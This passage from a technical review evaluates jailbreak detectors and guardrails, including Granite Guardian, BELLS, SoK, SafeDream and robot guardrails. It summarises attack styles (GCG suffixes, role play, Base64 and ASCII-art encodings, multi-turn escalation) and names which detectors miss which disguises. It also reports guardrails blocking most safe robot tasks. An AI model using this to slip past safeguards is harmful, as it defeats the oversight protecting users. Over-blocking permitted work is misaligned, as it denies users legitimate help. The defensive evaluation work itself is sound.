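GuardBench therefore tests whether prompts and responses are safe, and IBM's description is wrong about hallucination. Later in the same post, IBM Research describes the leaderboard more accurately, as a measure of how well classifiers flag harmful or malicious prompts and responses. The confusion may come from Granite Guardian, which IBM did train to detect hallucinations. The prompt collections may well include jailbreaks, but the leaderboard doesn't score them separately.

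Granite Guardian 3.1 8B has the highest average F1 of the listed models, 86.4, compared with 82.2 for the best NVIDIA model and 78.3 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Although IBM trained it only on English data, its F1 was about 85 or higher in all four other languages. Five of the six columns contain prompts, so the average mostly reflects how well a model judges prompts.

### What changed by version 4.1

IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1 8B in April 2026. Its new template, described in IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, still includes one question per call. The question now comes after the conversation and is about whether a text meets a criterion instead of whether it is harmful. A criterion can be one of IBM's ready-made definitions, such as jailbreaking or groundedness, or any rule a developer writes, such as a limit of three sentences.

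The meaning of a "yes" from Granite Guardian depends on the criterion. Yes means the answer failed if the criterion is "the answer contains unsupported claims", but passed if it is "the answer has at most three sentences". *GraniteGuardian*, the documentation for Mozilla.ai's software for running the model, tells developers to phrase every criterion as a violation, because the software treats yes as a failure. If a developer wrote a requirement instead, the software would block answers that met it and let through answers that didn't.

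IBM's template also refers to "the last assistant's text" in every call, although a jailbreak is in the user's message. IBM's example check for personal data in a user's message keeps the same wording. A developer who screens prompts should test whether the wording affects the results.

The model can now write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In IBM's documentation for the previous version, 3.3, the model works through the earlier example about Andy Warhol's film *Eat* and marks the wrong date as the error. That could help an operator correct an answer instead of rejecting it. But IBM Research warns that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, and in its tests of version 4.1 the reasoning hardly changed the average scores for safety or groundedness.

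The table below gives IBM's results when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good cases that a model passes and the share of bad cases that it flags, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Measure | 3.1 8B | 3.3 8B | 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | F1 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Groundedness | Balanced accuracy | 0.709 | 0.761 | 0.760 |
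| Errors in calls to software tools | Balanced accuracy | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Developers' own formatting rules | Balanced accuracy | Not given | 0.458 | 0.844 |

Both the datasets and the measure for groundedness have changed since 2024, so the drop from 0.854 to 0.760 doesn't show that the model has become worse. The safety test uses the same collections of harmful content as the original paper, so there is still no separate score for jailbreaks.

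The average for groundedness also combines gains on some datasets with losses on others. From version 3.3 to 4.1, balanced accuracy fell from 0.669 to 0.598 on one set of news summaries and rose from 0.720 to 0.783 on a set called WiCE. A company should test a new version on its own documents before switching, even if the average is unchanged.

IBM recommends the main Granite Guardian model for monitoring and spot checks where moderate cost and delay are acceptable. For tighter limits, it offers a much smaller model, with 38 million parameters, that detects only hate, abuse and profanity. IBM also warns that adversarial attacks may cause Granite Guardian to produce unexpected or harmful outputs.

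### The comparison IBM has not reported

Granite Guardian could work well even if training on several risks together didn't help. To test whether it helped, IBM could train three copies of one Granite model, one on the jailbreak data, one on the grounding data and one on both. The copy trained on both would need the same jailbreak and grounding examples as the other two, and IBM would have to run the same tests on all three. Neither the 2024 paper nor the model card for version 4.1 reports such an experiment.

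IBM's reported training comparisons don't show whether jailbreak examples helped the detector judge grounding, or whether grounding examples helped it detect jailbreaks. Padhi and colleagues found that starting from Granite's chat model worked better than starting from the version without chat training. They suggest that earlier safety training had already taught the chat model to distinguish desirable from undesirable outcomes. For version 4.1, IBM Research compared the finished detector with the ordinary Granite 4.1 model given only a prompt. Balanced accuracy on the formatting rules was 0.569 for the ordinary model and 0.844 for the detector, which shows that the detector's training as a whole helped with custom rules.

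Comparing successive versions also doesn't show whether adding tasks harms performance on the existing ones. Between 3.3 and 4.1, Granite Guardian became far better at applying developers' own rules, while its safety F1 fell by 0.02 and its groundedness score barely moved. But IBM built the new version on a newer language model, as IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* explains, and a better starting model could have hidden a loss from the added tasks.

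Much of a detector's skill may come from that underlying model. Bassani and Sanchez found that a general-purpose model of comparable size was competitive with specialised guardrail models without extra training. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the Granite Guardian project, credited the original Granite model for the detector's good results in languages missing from its own training data. If this is right, one model may handle several risks well mainly because of the language ability it had before it was trained as a detector, even if training it to detect jailbreaks does not improve how it checks grounding.

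## Testing jailbreak detectors on labelled prompts

The simplest test of a jailbreak detector needs no language model behind it. An evaluator collects malicious and harmless prompts, labels them, runs the detector on each one and counts the errors. The test is cheap, and anyone with the same prompts can repeat it. But the result depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator collects. For the staff handbook assistant, they could be of four kinds:

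| | Plain wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request | "What does my manager earn?" | A film scene in which a payroll clerk reads the salary list aloud |
| Harmless request | "How much leave do I get?" | A film scene in which a payroll clerk explains the leave rules |

Only the film scene about salaries is a jailbreak. If a test contained only prompts of that kind and plain questions about leave, a detector could get full marks by flagging every mention of salaries or every film scene, and the evaluator could not tell which it was doing.

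### Fifteen defences on the same prompts

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, compared 15 defences. They work at IBM, and one of the 15 is IBM's Granite Guardian. They trained four simple detectors themselves: a random forest based only on which words a prompt contains, and three small language models (BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2). The others include Llama Guard 2, Protect AI's prompt-injection detector, a tool called LangKit that compares prompts with known jailbreaks, and an input rail modelled on NeMo Guardrails.

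The malicious prompts range from plain harmful questions to role-play prompts that users shared on Reddit and Discord. Some come from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Others come from attack programs, including GCG, which appends a near-gibberish string to a harmful request and adjusts the string until a model complies. The harmless prompts include ordinary instructions, chat messages and questions people typed into Google.

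Zizzo and colleagues built two test sets. The first has 1,844 malicious and 9,543 harmless prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. The second has 376 malicious and 10,327 harmless prompts from nine datasets not used to train their own four detectors. They report accuracy, F1, recall and precision, plus AUC for some of the detectors. The false positive rates in the table follow from their precision figures and the number of prompts of each kind.

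| Detector | Recall, first set | FPR, first set | Recall, second set | FPR, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 0.1% | 39.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Protect AI v2 | 21.7% | 0.6% | 55.1% | 1.5% |
| LangKit, known jailbreaks | 40.6% | 1.9% | 65.4% | 1.6% |
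| NeMo-style rail | 84.7% | 36% | 51.9% | 63% |

On unfamiliar data, DeBERTa lost little recall, but its false positive rate rose about sevenfold and its precision fell from 97.8% to 53.3%. Precision fell partly because only 3.5% of the prompts in the second set are malicious, compared with 16% in the first. That difference alone would have lowered precision to about 89%. The rest is a real decline in performance, but unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of it. Granite Guardian, Llama Guard and Protect AI, which Zizzo and colleagues had not trained on the first set, also gave two to three times as many false alarms on the second, so its harmless prompts are probably harder for most detectors.

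DeBERTa also uses far less memory and time than Granite Guardian. It needs under 0.4 GB and about 0.02 seconds per prompt, compared with 16 GB and nearly a second. Zizzo and colleagues conclude from its good results that a small classifier is competitive with a fraction of the resources, provided the public datasets represent real jailbreaks well. They add that large models may cope better with new attacks, in which case the public datasets are not rich enough to show it.

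The results also vary with the style of attack. One of the 15 defences, a perplexity filter, flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability. That should work on GCG's gibberish but not on fluent text such as a film scene. The filter caught 9% of the malicious prompts in the first set and about one prompt in the second, which has no dataset of GCG attacks. The GCG prompts also make the comparison unfair. Zizzo and colleagues optimised them against the open model Vicuna-13B, so only the defences that rely on Vicuna faced attacks aimed at their own model.

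### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A detector can easily achieve a low false positive rate on recipes and trivia. XSTest, one of the datasets in the comparison, includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. These questions test whether a detector reacts to the alarming words or to what the user wants to do.

SmoothLLM is a defence that makes several slightly garbled copies of a prompt and checks whether the model refuses them. The garbling breaks a GCG string, so the string no longer disguises the harmful request. Zizzo and colleagues found that SmoothLLM gave many false alarms on XSTest and on BoolQ, a set of Google questions, which its original evaluation had not revealed.

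How an evaluator counts refusals can also add false alarms. Zizzo and colleagues decided whether Vicuna had refused a prompt by searching its answer for certain phrases. Their list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "Hello!", so an answer containing that greeting would count as a refusal.

The rail modelled on NeMo Guardrails prompts Vicuna with a long policy, which includes a rule against messages that contain code. An employee asking for help with a spreadsheet formula could break that rule. The rail's 63% false positive rate therefore partly reflects a strict policy and an old model, and doesn't show how NeMo Guardrails performs in general.

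### Harmful topics and disguised requests

On the first set, Llama Guard 2 has a recall of 73%, against 22% for Protect AI's detector. On the second set, its recall is 50%, against 55%. The difference between the sets is probably due to their mix of prompts, since Llama Guard looks for harmful topics and Protect AI's detector looks for attempts to manipulate the model. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, about half of the malicious prompts in the first set are plain harmful requests, while about three quarters of those in the second set are jailbreaks in the narrower sense, such as prompts that tell the model to play a character with no rules.

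*GuardNet* (2026), a paper on small neural detectors, reports an extreme case in which Protect AI's detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on one test set that overlapped with public data. On JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, its F1 was 0.000, meaning that it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. However, the JailbreakBench requests are undisguised, so a detector built to find manipulation might ignore them even if it had memorised nothing. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could disguise the 100 harmful requests in new ways and run the detector again.

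### Prompts the detector may have seen before

A detector can benefit from cues about which dataset a prompt came from, even when no test prompt appears in its training data. Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of several language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on that dataset. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

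Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron, so a classifier that recognises an Enron email can label it correctly without having learned anything about attacks. Recognising the source is also easy, as another of Fomin's classifiers identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. The problem also affects datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts, where accuracy still dropped by 12.5 points.

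Direct leakage is harder to prove. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that public prompts had leaked into its training data.

The two groups of prompts aren't comparable, however. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a detector that never flagged anything would get about 38% of the public prompts right and 7% of the new ones. Even allowing for the different mix, Qwen3Guard caught at least 85% of the public attacks and at most 36% of the new ones. Leakage could explain that, but the new prompts may also be harder, since over half of them present a harmful request as research or business. Young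 recommends judging detectors mainly by how well they generalise. Granite Guardian 3.2 does best on this measure, with a gap of 6.5 points, but a detector that guessed at random would have no gap.

Leakage can also come from the model that writes the test prompts. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model won by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. Another Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts. After a model from outside the comparison paraphrased those prompts, the winner's rate fell to 94%, while no other detector's score changed much.

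### A perfect score without word order

Some public sets may now be too easy to distinguish a good detector from a very good one. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes a detector built on Mamba-130M, a small state-space model that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The paper is mainly about proving that small changes to the input cannot alter a classifier's verdict, and the proof covers only a toy classifier. The result relevant to testing comes from a linear probe, a much simpler method used for comparison.

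The probe averages Mamba's token embeddings for the prompt and applies logistic regression to the result, without running the language model. Thapliyal reports an AUC of 1.000 on three public collections, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe detected all 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench and 398 of 400 in HarmBench. These two are better tests than JailbreakBench, which also supplied training prompts.

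Averaging discards word order, so the probe must give the same score to "Can I report my boss for threatening to hurt me?" and "Can I hurt my boss for threatening to report me?", which contain the same words. If the probe can still rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one, vocabulary alone is enough to pass the test, and a detector that understood each request perfectly could not get a higher AUC. The sets may still expose a very poor detector, but they cannot distinguish between good ones.

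The choice of harmless prompts matters as much. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so Thapliyal had to take the harmless ones from elsewhere. The paper describes 30 easy prompts, such as recipes and trivia, and 50 "hard negatives", legitimate questions on subjects such as security, chemistry and medicine, but one of its figures shows 70 hard negatives. Thapliyal doesn't say which of these prompts the AdvBench and HarmBench results used. If they were mostly recipes and trivia, a perfect AUC would be unremarkable. Even 70 hard negatives would be a small sample, since a detector that wrongly flags 4% of such prompts would flag none of the 70 about one time in 17.

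Thapliyal's main detector has an AUC of 0.981 on AdvBench and 0.947 on HarmBench, but at its default threshold it flagged 55.7% of the hard negatives. Raising the threshold cut the false positive rate to 1% with 99% recall. An operator who could test only on prompts about recipes and trivia would have had no reason to raise it.

HarmBench was hard for Fomin's classifiers. One that used the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on the other datasets classified only 43% of HarmBench correctly. Fomin's training data was far more varied, with tens of thousands of harmless prompts and several kinds of attack, so harmful vocabulary may have been a less reliable clue. A dataset's difficulty therefore depends partly on what the evaluator trains the classifier on and what they compare the dataset with.

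### Tests for failures that nobody foresaw

Dorn and colleagues argued in 2024 that a safeguard should also face failures its makers did not have in mind. New failures turn up after every release of a major product, so a detector that recognises only last year's jailbreaks gives little warning of this year's. They proposed three groups of tests for BELLS:

- Established tests use existing datasets of known failures, so that buyers can compare products.
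- Emerging tests are small collections of recent failures, such as jailbreaks that spell out words in ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). Independent testers could keep some of these private so that no one can train on them.
- Next-generation tests cover systems for which few safeguards exist yet, such as agents that take a long series of actions.

In 2024, Dorn and colleagues built only one of these tests, a next-generation test based on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games. A language model played the games and was told to behave ethically in half of the runs and as unethically as possible in the other half. The researchers then removed the instruction from each of the 200 game records, and the detector had to identify which instruction the model had received. A simple detector scored 0.97 after 80 steps, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

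That label records what the model was told to do, which isn't always what it did. Some games offer few harmless choices, so even an obedient, ethical player does some damage. But unlike single prompts, the test can include misbehaviour that spans several steps. An agent might make a promise at step 3 and break it at step 30, which a detector that reads one step at a time would miss.

Emerging tests are hard to keep unforeseen because developers can train on them once they are public. Dorn and colleagues expected some to become established tests. But detectors can still do badly on a test that has been made public. Two years after Dorn and colleagues suggested ASCII art, *BELLS-O* found that the median detector caught 11.6% of harmful requests written that way, and 17 of the 19 detectors caught fewer than half. The other two also flagged most harmless requests in ASCII art, so they were probably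 reacting to the format.

### General models against specialised detectors

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, turned BELLS into a full comparison of misuse detectors, leaving out other failures such as hallucinations. They collected 990 plain prompts, split equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, with 30 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. They then made more than 5,000 disguised versions in three styles: stories and role play, encodings such as Base64 or reversed text, and prompts that an attacking language model had refined over several attempts.

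They compared five specialised products with six general models, which they told to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The experiments date from January and February 2025, so all the general models are now old. The score combines three rates:

BELLS score = ¼ × recall on disguised harmful prompts + ¼ × recall on plain harmful prompts + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

| System | Type | Recall, plain | Recall, disguised | FPR | BELLS score |
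|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
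| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The original table appears to have the headings of its two recall columns the wrong way round. The paper's results by harm category match the column headed "adversarial", so the table here swaps them.)

Each of the six general models scored higher than all five products. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse depends mainly on a model's general abilities, and they recommend building detectors on the strongest models. They call this a "bitter lesson", after the observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-built ones.

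The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the ranking. NeMo, the best of the specialised products, was a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. GPT-4 came first, but it had helped to label the prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it a slight advantage, even though people reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts.

The ranking also depends on how much weight each kind of prompt gets. On disguised prompts alone, LLM Guard, another Protect AI product, did better than DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large, and it raised no false alarms on the harmless prompts. It ranks below them because it catches almost no plain harmful requests, which count for as much as disguised ones. Mariaccia and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that a real filter has to stop every kind of misuse. That is reasonable for a company with only one filter, but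 a company that already has a separate filter for harmful topics would care more about the disguised prompts.

An average can also hide a complete failure on one type of attack. In the recall on disguised prompts, stories and role play have a weight of about 70%, encodings 19% and the refined attacks 11%. A detector that missed every encoded prompt and caught everything else would still score 81%. LLM Guard scores 79.9%, and Mariaccia and colleagues report that it fails on simple encodings such as Base64, which an attacker who learned this would use. The general models also have a weak category. GPT-4 caught only 9 of 30 harmful requests for expert advice, but every one about physical harm.

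The general models often answered prompts that they had classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of these prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate check could therefore help even if it used the same model as the assistant.

### Harmless requests in disguise

The BELLS score leaves out harmless requests in disguise, because Mariaccia and colleagues thought it unclear whether a detector should flag them. A detector can therefore flag every request written as a film scene without lowering its score. *BELLS-O*, the project's 2026 successor, labels these disguised requests harmless and counts each flag as an error. The median false positive rate on them was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Its false positive rate was 10.1% in the 2025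 test, where the harmless prompts were not disguised.

These rates don't predict how often employees would face false alarms. Few people put a question about leave into Base64, and an operator might be content to block every encoded message. But people often ask chatbots for role play, such as scenes and dialogues, and a training manager who wanted a script about the leave rules could reasonably object if a detector flagged the request as an attack.

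Newer general models mostly made fewer errors of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false positive rate of 14.4%, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its recall rose only from 76.6% to 77.7%. A test without disguised harmless requests would not have shown most of the difference between them.

Mariaccia and colleagues assumed that misuse detection is one general ability and gave it a single score, while *BELLS-O* reports results for harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injection separately.

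A fixed list of prompts gives the attacker only one try, however carefully the evaluator chooses them. Thapliyal's main detector caught all the JailbreakBench attacks on a fixed list. But when an attack program had access to the detector's score and could replace one token at a time, it got 28 of 30 plain harmful requests past the detector within ten steps.

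## Testing jailbreak guardrails in front of a model under attack

A guardrail can classify jailbreaks well and still add little protection, because the model behind it already refuses many of them and a guardrail that catches only those adds nothing. To measure protection, an evaluator has to put the guardrail in front of a model, send attacks through both, and judge the final answers.

### Two guardrails for one assistant

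The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that get a forbidden answer. Without a guardrail, it measures only the model's resistance. Once a guardrail is added, an attack must get past both the guardrail and the model to succeed. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through. For a guardrail that reads prompts, the pass rate is 100% minus recall.

Suppose someone sends the staff handbook assistant 100 jailbreaks, each asking for a salary. By itself, the assistant refuses 80 and reveals a salary in the other 20. The company tries two guardrails:

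| Guardrail | Blocked, but the assistant would have refused anyway | Blocked, and would have succeeded | Pass rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| A | 65 | 5 | 30% | 15% |
| B | 12 | 18 | 70% | 2% |

On a labelled set of these prompts, A would score much higher, with a recall of 70% against 30% for B. But B protects this assistant far better because it catches the jailbreaks that work on the assistant. The ASR depends on the model as well as the guardrail. If the company switched to a model that never refused, every attack that passed the guardrail would succeed, and the ASR would be 30% with A and 70% with B.

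An evaluator can also count the guardrail's refusals separately from the model's. A guardrail that blocks a prompt replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so its blocks are easy to tell from the model's own refusals. The title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) refers to the share of refusals credited to the guardrail that the guardrail itself made. The paper warns that when a guardrail gets worse, the model may refuse much of what the guardrail newly lets through, so the ASR changes much less than the guardrail's performance. But the guardrail's share of refusals doesn't measure its benefit either. In the example, A accounts for 70 of 85 refusals and B for 30 of 98. To find out what a guardrail adds, the evaluator has to run the same attacks without it.

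Both rates also treat each prompt as a single try. If every new wording had an independent 2% chance of getting past B and the assistant, an attacker with 50 tries would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An attacker who learned from each refusal would probably need fewer tries.

### Nine guardrails against nine attacks

"SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of paper in which security researchers organise a field. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify jailbreak guardrails by six questions:

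| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| When does it act? | Before the model reads the prompt, while the model processes it, or after the model answers |
| How does it decide? | By fixed rules, with a classifier or statistic, or by asking a language model |
| How much does it judge at once? | Single tokens, a whole prompt or answer, or a conversation |
| Does it alter the prompt? | No (static), or yes, for example by garbling it (dynamic) |
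| Does it need the model's internal signals? | Yes or no |
| Does it give reasons? | Yes or no |

They then tested nine guardrails, four of them in two versions, in front of two old open models, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. The nine attacks belong to five families: handwritten prompts, prompts optimised by a program, prompts generated by another language model, requests that hide their purpose or are written in Bengali, and conversations that lead up to the request over several turns. Three of the attacks are adaptive, so each guardrail faced different prompts.

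GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, not correctness, and only a 5 counted as a success. The grader can also distort the ASR. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the grading model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, although these were about as long as the others and none was a refusal. Counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the ASR by 7 to 9 points for each defence. In the same paper, a guard model cut the ASR from about 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards left it within the margin of error of the undefended rate.

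Wang and colleagues measure security by ASR and pass rate, and they also measure the delay and graphics memory that a guardrail adds. They measure usefulness by the false positive rate on ordinary instructions and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Security figures mean little without the false positive rate. For example, *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a guardrail called QGuard stopped every attack in the paper's main test but also blocked nearly every harmless prompt.

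The table shows some of the guardrails that read only the prompt. The last column averages each guardrail's five scores from *SoK*. On each measure, the worst guardrail scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| Guardrail | Pass rate, Llama-3 | ASR, Llama-3 | ASR, Vicuna | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 62.3% | – |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 0.83 |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 36.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% | 0.79 |
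| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% | 50.6% | 0.65 |
| Perplexity filter | 95.8% | 23.9% | 57.0% | 0.62 |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% | 15.6% | 0.51 |

(The paper prints 64.9% for Vicuna without a guardrail, but its nine results average 62.3%.)

Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, let through about 60% of the attacks whether the model was Llama-3 or Vicuna, but the attack success rate (ASR) was twice as high with Vicuna. The difference is clearest for the Bengali prompts. Prompt Guard let all 315 through, so the ASR was the same as without a guardrail, 4.4% with Llama-3 and 25.4% with Vicuna. A paper that reported only the 4.4% would make Prompt Guard look excellent at stopping attacks in Bengali.

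### What the overall score rewards

GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, had the lowest ASR on both models, but it was also among the slowest and used the most memory. When WildGuard read the answer as well as the prompt, its false positive rate on OR-Bench fell from over 10% to under 5%, and the ASR with Llama-3 rose only from 14.3% to 15.8%, but it ran more slowly.

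The overall score gives delay and memory two fifths of the weight, so GuardReasoner comes last of the 13 versions. It ranks below the perplexity filter, which did not change the ASR with Llama-3. By the same formula, using no guardrail would score about 0.67 and beat seven of the 13. Wang and colleagues say that the best choice depends on the setting, which is a good reason not to use a single ranking. A company could instead decide how much delay and how many false alarms it can accept, then choose the guardrail with the lowest ASR within those limits.

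The score also favours guardrails that read answers. For these, *SoK* counts a pass only when a harmful answer gets through, so the model's refusals count in the guardrail's favour. The version of Llama Guard that reads answers ranks second overall, though it lowered the ASR with Llama-3 by just 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues count every answer that the guardrail lets through, including refusals. On the six attacks in their main test, all of which *SoK* also ran against Llama-3, this version of Llama Guard has a pass rate of about 9% by *SoK*'s method and 98% by theirs. Its ASR is about 9% in both papers.

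Small differences in ASR may also be due to chance. One adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time against Vicuna without a guardrail and 83% of the time with the perplexity filter, which blocked none of its prompts. The filter can't have caused that increase, so the attack must have gone differently in the two runs. Each run covered only 100 harmful requests. Evaluators comparing guardrails on adaptive attacks should repeat each run several times.

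### Raising the alarm before the model complies

Attackers who adapt can defeat detectors that do well on fixed sets of prompts. In *SoK*, an adaptive multi-turn attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against most guardrails.

Two teams can get very different results from the same detector, even on a fixed set of conversations. On one set of 600 multi-turn attacks against Llama-3, Prompt Guard had a pass rate of 99.5% in *SoK* and 0% in *SelfGrader*. Its pass rates on the other five attacks in *SelfGrader*'s main test agree across the two papers, so the most likely cause is how each team fed the conversations to the detector. Researchers who test detectors on multi-turn attacks need to specify how they do this.

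A guardrail for conversations also has to sound its alarm in time. Suppose an employee asks the assistant about pay bands, then about promotions, and by the fifth message has got it to reveal her manager's salary. An alarm at the sixth message is correct but too late. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measure this with what they call the detection lead:

lead = turn at which the model complies − turn at which the alarm sounds

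Three classifiers judge each of the model's answers, and the model counts as having complied at the first turn where at least two of them call the answer harmful. If that happens at turn 5, an alarm at turn 3 has a lead of 2, and an alarm at turn 6 has a lead of −1. A detector that flagged every opening message would have the largest possible lead, so lead is informative only alongside the false positive rate.

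The harmless conversations in this test are harder to tell from attacks than conversations about recipes or trivia would be. For each attack, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the topic of the first message, with a similar number of turns. For the employee's questions, this would be a harmless conversation about pay bands. If any of the three classifiers flagged a turn, they regenerated the conversation.

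Their detector, SafeDream, reads the model's internal signals at each turn and converts them into a risk score. Since one turn provides only weak evidence, SafeDream keeps a running total:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + Λ(t) − κ)

Λ(t) is the log-odds of the risk score at turn t, and κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If Λ(t) exceeds κ by 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 in the first three turns, these differences add up to 2.5. A threshold of 2.4 would trigger an alarm at turn 3, although no single turn would have done so. In harmless conversations, the total tends to stay near zero.

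When the running total is high but still below the threshold, a small model predicts how the risk would develop over the next three turns, first with messages from attacks and then with harmless ones. A large gap between the two predictions triggers an early alarm. Without this step, the average lead on the largest test set fell from 1.11 turns to 0.53. Without the running total, the lead grew to 1.49 turns, but the false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%.

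Across three test sets, SafeDream had an average lead of 1.06 to 1.20 turns and a false positive rate of 6.6% to 8.0%. All five ordinary guardrails had negative leads. On the largest set, WildGuard had a lead of −0.53 turns and a false positive rate of 22.4%. However, the comparison puts WildGuard at a disadvantage, because Yan and colleagues used it to check the model's answers, and it could hardly detect a harmful answer before the model had written one.

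Whether SafeDream's alarm comes early also depends on how the model's compliance is defined. If one classifier is enough to count the model as having complied, SafeDream's average lead on the largest set is −1.53, so the alarm usually comes too late. If all three classifiers must agree, the average lead is 1.54. Under every definition, SafeDream stays ahead of the other methods shown, which supports the ranking but not the claim that it warns before any harm is done.

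Even with matched topics, a detector might take a shortcut by learning to recognise the writer, because GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations and attack programs produced the attacks. The evidence on this is mixed. A version that looked at each turn separately had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than guessing, which suggests that single messages contain few clues. But in another experiment, Yan and colleagues removed the part of SafeDream that links the turns, which they say reduces it to judging single turns, and it still caught 83.0% of attacks with a false positive rate of 9.8%. Adding harmless conversations from real users would be a useful check.

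Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream with only one target model, Qwen2.5-7B. SafeDream needs the target model's internal signals, so a company that accesses a closed model through an API could not use it.

### Guardrails for household robots

When a model controls a robot, an attack succeeds if it causes physical harm. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), four of whom also worked on *SoK*, tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o. The robot received 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, such as instructions that would start a fire. The unsafe instructions came in five jailbroken forms.

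The benchmark measures a bypass rate and a hazard success rate, which correspond to the pass rate and the ASR. The bypass rate is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervenes, and the hazard success rate is the share that end in the intended harm. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of attacks ended in harm. Some of the others probably failed because the robot lacked the skill to carry them out, since it completed only 64.8% of the safe tasks. A more capable robot could therefore do more harm with the same guardrail.

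| Guardrail | Reads | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Text | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Text and image | 66.1% | 34.1% | 11.7% |
| EMBGuard | Text | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% |
| EMBGuard | Text and image | 66.2% | 31.2% | 19.4% |
| RoboSafe | Text | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% |

(The Llama Guard and EMBGuard results are for checks on the robot's plan, before it moves.)

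RoboSafe, which checks every movement just before the robot makes it, prevented the most harm. But it also blocked 91% of the safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.3% of the safe tasks. Another guardrail, RoboGuard, had a bypass rate of 82.1% but a hazard success rate of only 23.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low hazard success rate to RoboGuard sending rejected plans back for revision. However, RoboGuard could not have sent back plans it didn't reject, so either the bypass rate includes some revised plans or something else prevented the harm.

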